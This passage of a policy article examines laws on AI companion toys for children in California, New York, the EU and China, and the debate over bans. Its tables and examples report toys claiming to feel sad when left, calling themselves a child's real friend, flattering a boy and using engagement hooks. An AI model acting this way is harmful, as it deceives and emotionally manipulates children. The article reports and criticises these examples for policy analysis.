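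In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act requires the provider of an AI system that interacts directly with people to make sure they know it is AI by the time they first use it. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The EU's 2026 Omnibus postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems but left this date unchanged. Toys have no exemption, but a provider needn't give the notice where the fact is obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", which few 4-year-olds are. The Act's preamble says that providers should take account of users' age when a system is meant for children, so a toy maker would be unwise to rely on what is obvious to a parent.

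None of the notices that current laws require mentions feelings. A child can know that a toy is a machine and still think it gets scared or lonely, so a toy could give every required notice on time without making her any less sure that it misses her.

### Whether reminders can do harm

Linnea Laestadius of the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee and Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University argue in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that repeated reminders may be useless or even harmful. Their article, which the Milwaukee public radio station WUWM describes as an opinion piece, is based on earlier research about people's relationships with chatbots.

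The University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* starts with studies in which people became strongly attached to chatbot companions even though they knew the companions weren't human. It quotes Campos-Castillo's view that people confide in a chatbot "precisely because they know it isn't human" and so won't judge or tease them. Since confiding makes people feel closer, a reminder could strengthen the attachment it was supposed to weaken.

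The University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say* also warns that reminders could cause distress. Someone who turns to a chatbot because they have nobody else may feel worse when told that it isn't a person. The researchers add that the risk probably depends on the subject of the conversation and is lower when the conversation is less emotional. They want research into how best to deliver reminders.

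The argument fits a lonely teenager well, since the adolescents who preferred the caring chatbot in Kim and colleagues' study tended to be more stressed and anxious. A notice that appears on a timer could interrupt such a teenager while they are describing a bad day.

It fits 8- and 9-year-olds less clearly. In the first Amsterdam experiment, an adult corrected the child far more often than any of these laws requires, and closeness hardly changed. This result doesn't support the idea that reminders strengthen attachment at this age. But the experiment didn't measure distress, so it can't rule out harm to a lonely child.

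The first step of the argument only partly applies to preschoolers. A 4-year-old probably knows that her rabbit isn't human, so she would learn nothing from being reminded, but she may not know that it can't be sad. She is also unlikely to have chosen the rabbit because she thought it would keep her secrets. Yadira Vargas, who works with families in California, told 23ABC that a familiar stuffed animal may encourage children to share more than they would with something they recognise as an online platform. If Vargas is right, explaining what the toy is might make a child confide less, which is the opposite of what Campos-Castillo expects with older users.

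A mother of four told 23ABC that it would be hard to explain to a child how something can sound caring without having feelings. A legislature can easily specify how often a company must give a notice, but it is much harder to word the notice so that a 4-year-old will understand it, or to keep it from interrupting her while she is talking about a quarrel at home.

### The bans in California and New York

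California's SB 867 avoids these problems by banning toys that include a companion chatbot. From 1 January 2027 to 1 January 2031, nobody may make, sell or exchange one, or offer one to a retailer. The Senate approved the final version 39 to 0, and Newsom signed it on the same day as SB 1119.

The law defines a toy as a physical product "designed, marketed, or manufactured" for play by children under 16. CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026) shows that legislators lowered the age limit from 18 and replaced a definition that depended on what the manufacturer had designed or intended. A company that advertises a cuddly robot to children will therefore find it harder to argue that it meant the robot for adults. Mondaq expects legal challenges to many of the children's laws that Newsom signed that day.

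Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's ban, S.9408-A, on 24 November 2026. It takes effect on 22 February 2027 and lasts five years, according to Anews' *New York bans AI chatbot toys for 5 years* (2026). Shops could therefore still sell the toys for Christmas 2026. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lets the attorney general seek up to $15,000 a day for each violation without proving that the toy injured anyone. It uses the federal definition of a children's toy, which, according to ConsumerAffairs, is a toy designed or intended for children aged 12 or younger. A chatbot robot made for 14-year-olds would break California's law but not New York's.

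New York also borrows its definition of an AI companion, from the 2025 law that requires the notices. As set out in the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025), the system must be designed to simulate "a sustained human or human-like relationship" by doing three things:

- keeping information from earlier sessions, and the user's preferences, to personalise the conversation and keep the user engaged
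- asking "unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions"
- carrying on a continuing dialogue about matters personal to the user

A toy has to meet all of these conditions, because the word "and" joins them. None of them depends on what the toy claims to feel. California's definition puts more weight on what the system can do, and treats humanlike features as one way of meeting a user's social needs.

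### Three toys under the definitions

Suppose a shop stocks three toys. One is a wheeled robot that obeys commands such as "turn left" and "dance". Another is a doll that plays a recording of "I love you" or "I missed you" when a child presses its hand. The third is a bear that runs on a language model and says "I'm a toy, so I don't have feelings" whenever a child asks if it has feelings. On Monday a girl tells the bear she is afraid of the neighbour's dog. On Tuesday, before she mentions the dog, the bear asks whether she is still scared.

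| Toy | Claims to have feelings | New York's toy ban | California's toy ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice-command robot | No | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Doll with recorded phrases | Yes | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Bear that remembers worries | No | Applies | Very probably applies |

The robot doesn't remember the child or ask about her worries. If its maker added a language model to let it chat about dinosaurs, but erased each conversation afterwards, New York's ban still wouldn't apply. California's might, if a court thought the robot could sustain a relationship. California exempts stand-alone voice assistants only if they neither sustain a relationship nor produce replies likely to stir a user's emotions.

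ConsumerAffairs confirms that New York's definition doesn't cover a doll with recorded phrases. Such a doll's "I missed you" is false, but the doll can't answer a child, remember her or call after her when she leaves. She has to imagine those things, much as she would with a teddy bear.

The bear meets all three of New York's conditions, and telling children it has no feelings doesn't exempt it. The definition expressly includes platonic companionship and describes how the system behaves, so the bear's maker would seem to have only a weak argument that a toy which denies having feelings isn't designed to simulate a relationship. A legislature could also have good reason to ban the bear despite this disclosure, because its memory creates privacy risks and can make it seem to care.

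The definition also exempts some dishonest toys. New York's ban would not cover a bear that tells a child it loves her and will be sad without her if the bear lacks the long-term memory the definition requires. Makers who want to keep selling in New York have an incentive to remove a toy's long-term memory or its unprompted questions about feelings. Either change would protect children, but the toy could still tell them it has feelings.

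### New York's rules on what a chatbot may claim

The forgetful bear would still have to comply with S.9051-B, which Hochul signed on 28 October 2026 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026) points out that the law reaches well beyond products marketed as companions. It covers generative AI that holds a continuing conversation in writing or speech. The text of the law, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has no exemption for toys. A company may not offer any of a dozen "unsafe" features unless it has checked that the user is an adult. Each violation can cost up to $25,000.

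Several of these features match things that toys have said or done in tests and observations.

| Prohibited in conversations with minors | Example from an AI toy |
|---|---|
| Suggesting that it is "human, alive, or experiences human emotions" | Miko 3 would "feel very sad" if the tester left |
| Implying a personal relationship | Bondu was "real as your friend" |
| Presenting outputs as personal opinions, or making emotional appeals | A Curio toy named its favourite number |
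| Flattery | A Curio toy agreed that a boy was really smart |

The law also prohibits chatbots from asking unprompted questions about the user's emotions or encouraging the user to keep conversations secret. A chatbot may not use personal information that a child gave it more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. A toy bear that asks a child on Tuesday about a fear the child mentioned on Monday would therefore break both this law and the toy ban. Because the rules apply to whoever runs the chatbot, they should also protect children whose parents bought a toy before the ban.

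Unlike the notice laws, S.9051-B describes chatbots as non-sentient. It prohibits features that deceive minors about a chatbot's "mechanical and non-sentient nature". OpenAI and Anthropic have avoided saying so firmly that their own models aren't sentient. Under S.9051-B, a company doesn't have to make its toy deny having feelings, but it might face legal trouble if the toy told a child that experts aren't sure.

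An output counts as deceptive if it tends to deceive minors, including "credulous and unthinking minors". This test is close to the Sharkeys' view that a robot can deceive without anyone intending it to. It also suits toys much better than the EU's standard of an observant and circumspect person, because it is based on the child most likely to believe what she hears.

The rules are broad enough to cause problems for pretend play. The ban on claiming emotions also covers presenting the chatbot as a "fictional individual or character", so a toy that plays a lonely dragon may break the law even if the dragon is lonely only during the game. The toy could probably still tell a story about a lonely dragon, because the feelings would then belong to a character it isn't playing. A parent who finds pretend play exhausting and wants help with it may think the distinction absurd.

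The New York law could also restrict tutoring robots. It exempts narrow research and technical assistance but has no general exemption for teaching. Even the factual Chicago robot remembered what pupils said and invited them to share their own experiences. A school that used a similar robot might have to stop it from remembering personal details, and perhaps from acting as a teacher at all, since the law also prohibits implying "an authority figure role".

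Critics have focused on this breadth. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that works on data protection, told the Associated Press that several categories are broad or undefined. In Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, she questions "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Tech:NYC, an industry group, also calls the language vague and warns against cutting children off from tools that help them learn, according to Khaleej Times' *New York passes law restricting minors' use of AI chatbots* (2026). The complaint is partly fair, since "I like your drawing" could be an opinion, flattery or good manners.

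But the law may not cover curiosity hooks such as "Before you go, guess what I found!", which claim no emotion or friendship. It restricts outputs designed to increase engagement only when they override the chatbot's safety guardrails, and a hook needn't do that. The attorney general can restrict other features by regulation if they simulate companionship or deceive minors, but a hook doesn't obviously do either.

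### The European Union and China

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, but the EU has not banned companion toys as a category. The prohibition applies only if a system materially distorts a person's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The company needn't have intended the distortion. The European Commission's guidelines give the example of an AI toy that draws children into increasingly risky challenges. A toy that looks sad to get a child to stay for one more game has changed her behaviour, but a regulator would struggle to call the harm significant unless it happened night after night.

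From August 2030, the EU's new Toy Safety Regulation will require makers to assess a toy's hazards before selling it, including the risks digital toys pose to children's mental health. This puts the first duty to look for harm on the manufacturer, as the Sharkeys recommended. Its effect will depend on whether makers must test an affectionate toy with children or can simply declare it harmless.

China's rules on humanlike AI services took effect in July 2026. The draft that regulators published in December 2025 covered services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with users through text, images, sound or video, which would include many talking toys. It required a reminder after two hours of continuous use and a guardian's consent before a minor could use an emotional companion. Unlike New York's October law, it also required companies to give users an easy way to leave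 and prohibited them from obstructing users who wanted to stop.

### Pausing sales or studying the toys

The Toy Association opposes moratoriums and wants researchers to study the toys' safety instead. In *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026), the Reason Foundation, a libertarian research group, argued to California's legislators that the ban is too broad and would deny children potentially useful technology and discourage investment and collaboration within the industry. The Civil Justice Association of California and the California Retailers Association also opposed the bill, according to the California Legislature's *SB 867 (Padilla)*.

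The honest bear shows that the bans are broad, since they make little distinction between a toy that falsely claims to have feelings and one that doesn't. The claim about lost benefits is weaker. The Chicago lessons give it some support for older pupils, but for preschoolers with a toy in the bedroom, it rests mostly on adults' hopes.

Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored New York's ban, answers that legislators should act before the toys become common. In the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes' Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate* (2026), he objects to a "rush to sell these toys to young children". He identifies a real problem with the industry's proposal. If companies keep selling the toys while researchers study them, families take the risk in the meantime, and a study that follows children for several years may not be finished until the toys have changed completely.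 A pause would instead make the companies bear the cost of waiting.

But a pause produces new evidence only if somebody does the research. The first version of Gounardes's bill, also titled *An Act to amend the general business law*, would have given state agencies four years to study together the toys' educational value, their risks to child development and how well parental controls work, according to LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S09408* (2026). The final text dropped the study, and California's law doesn't require one either. A bill in the US Senate does call for a study, but neither state's ban depends on its passing. New York's legislators could therefore hear the same arguments again when their ban ends in February 2032, with little new evidence about 4-year-olds.

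New York's ban could make that evidence harder to collect. It prohibits distributing chatbot toys as well as selling them, and has no exception for research. A university could probably still watch children play with a toy in its laboratory. But the kind of study most needed would lend toys to, say, 200 families for six months, and the attorney general might regard that as distribution.
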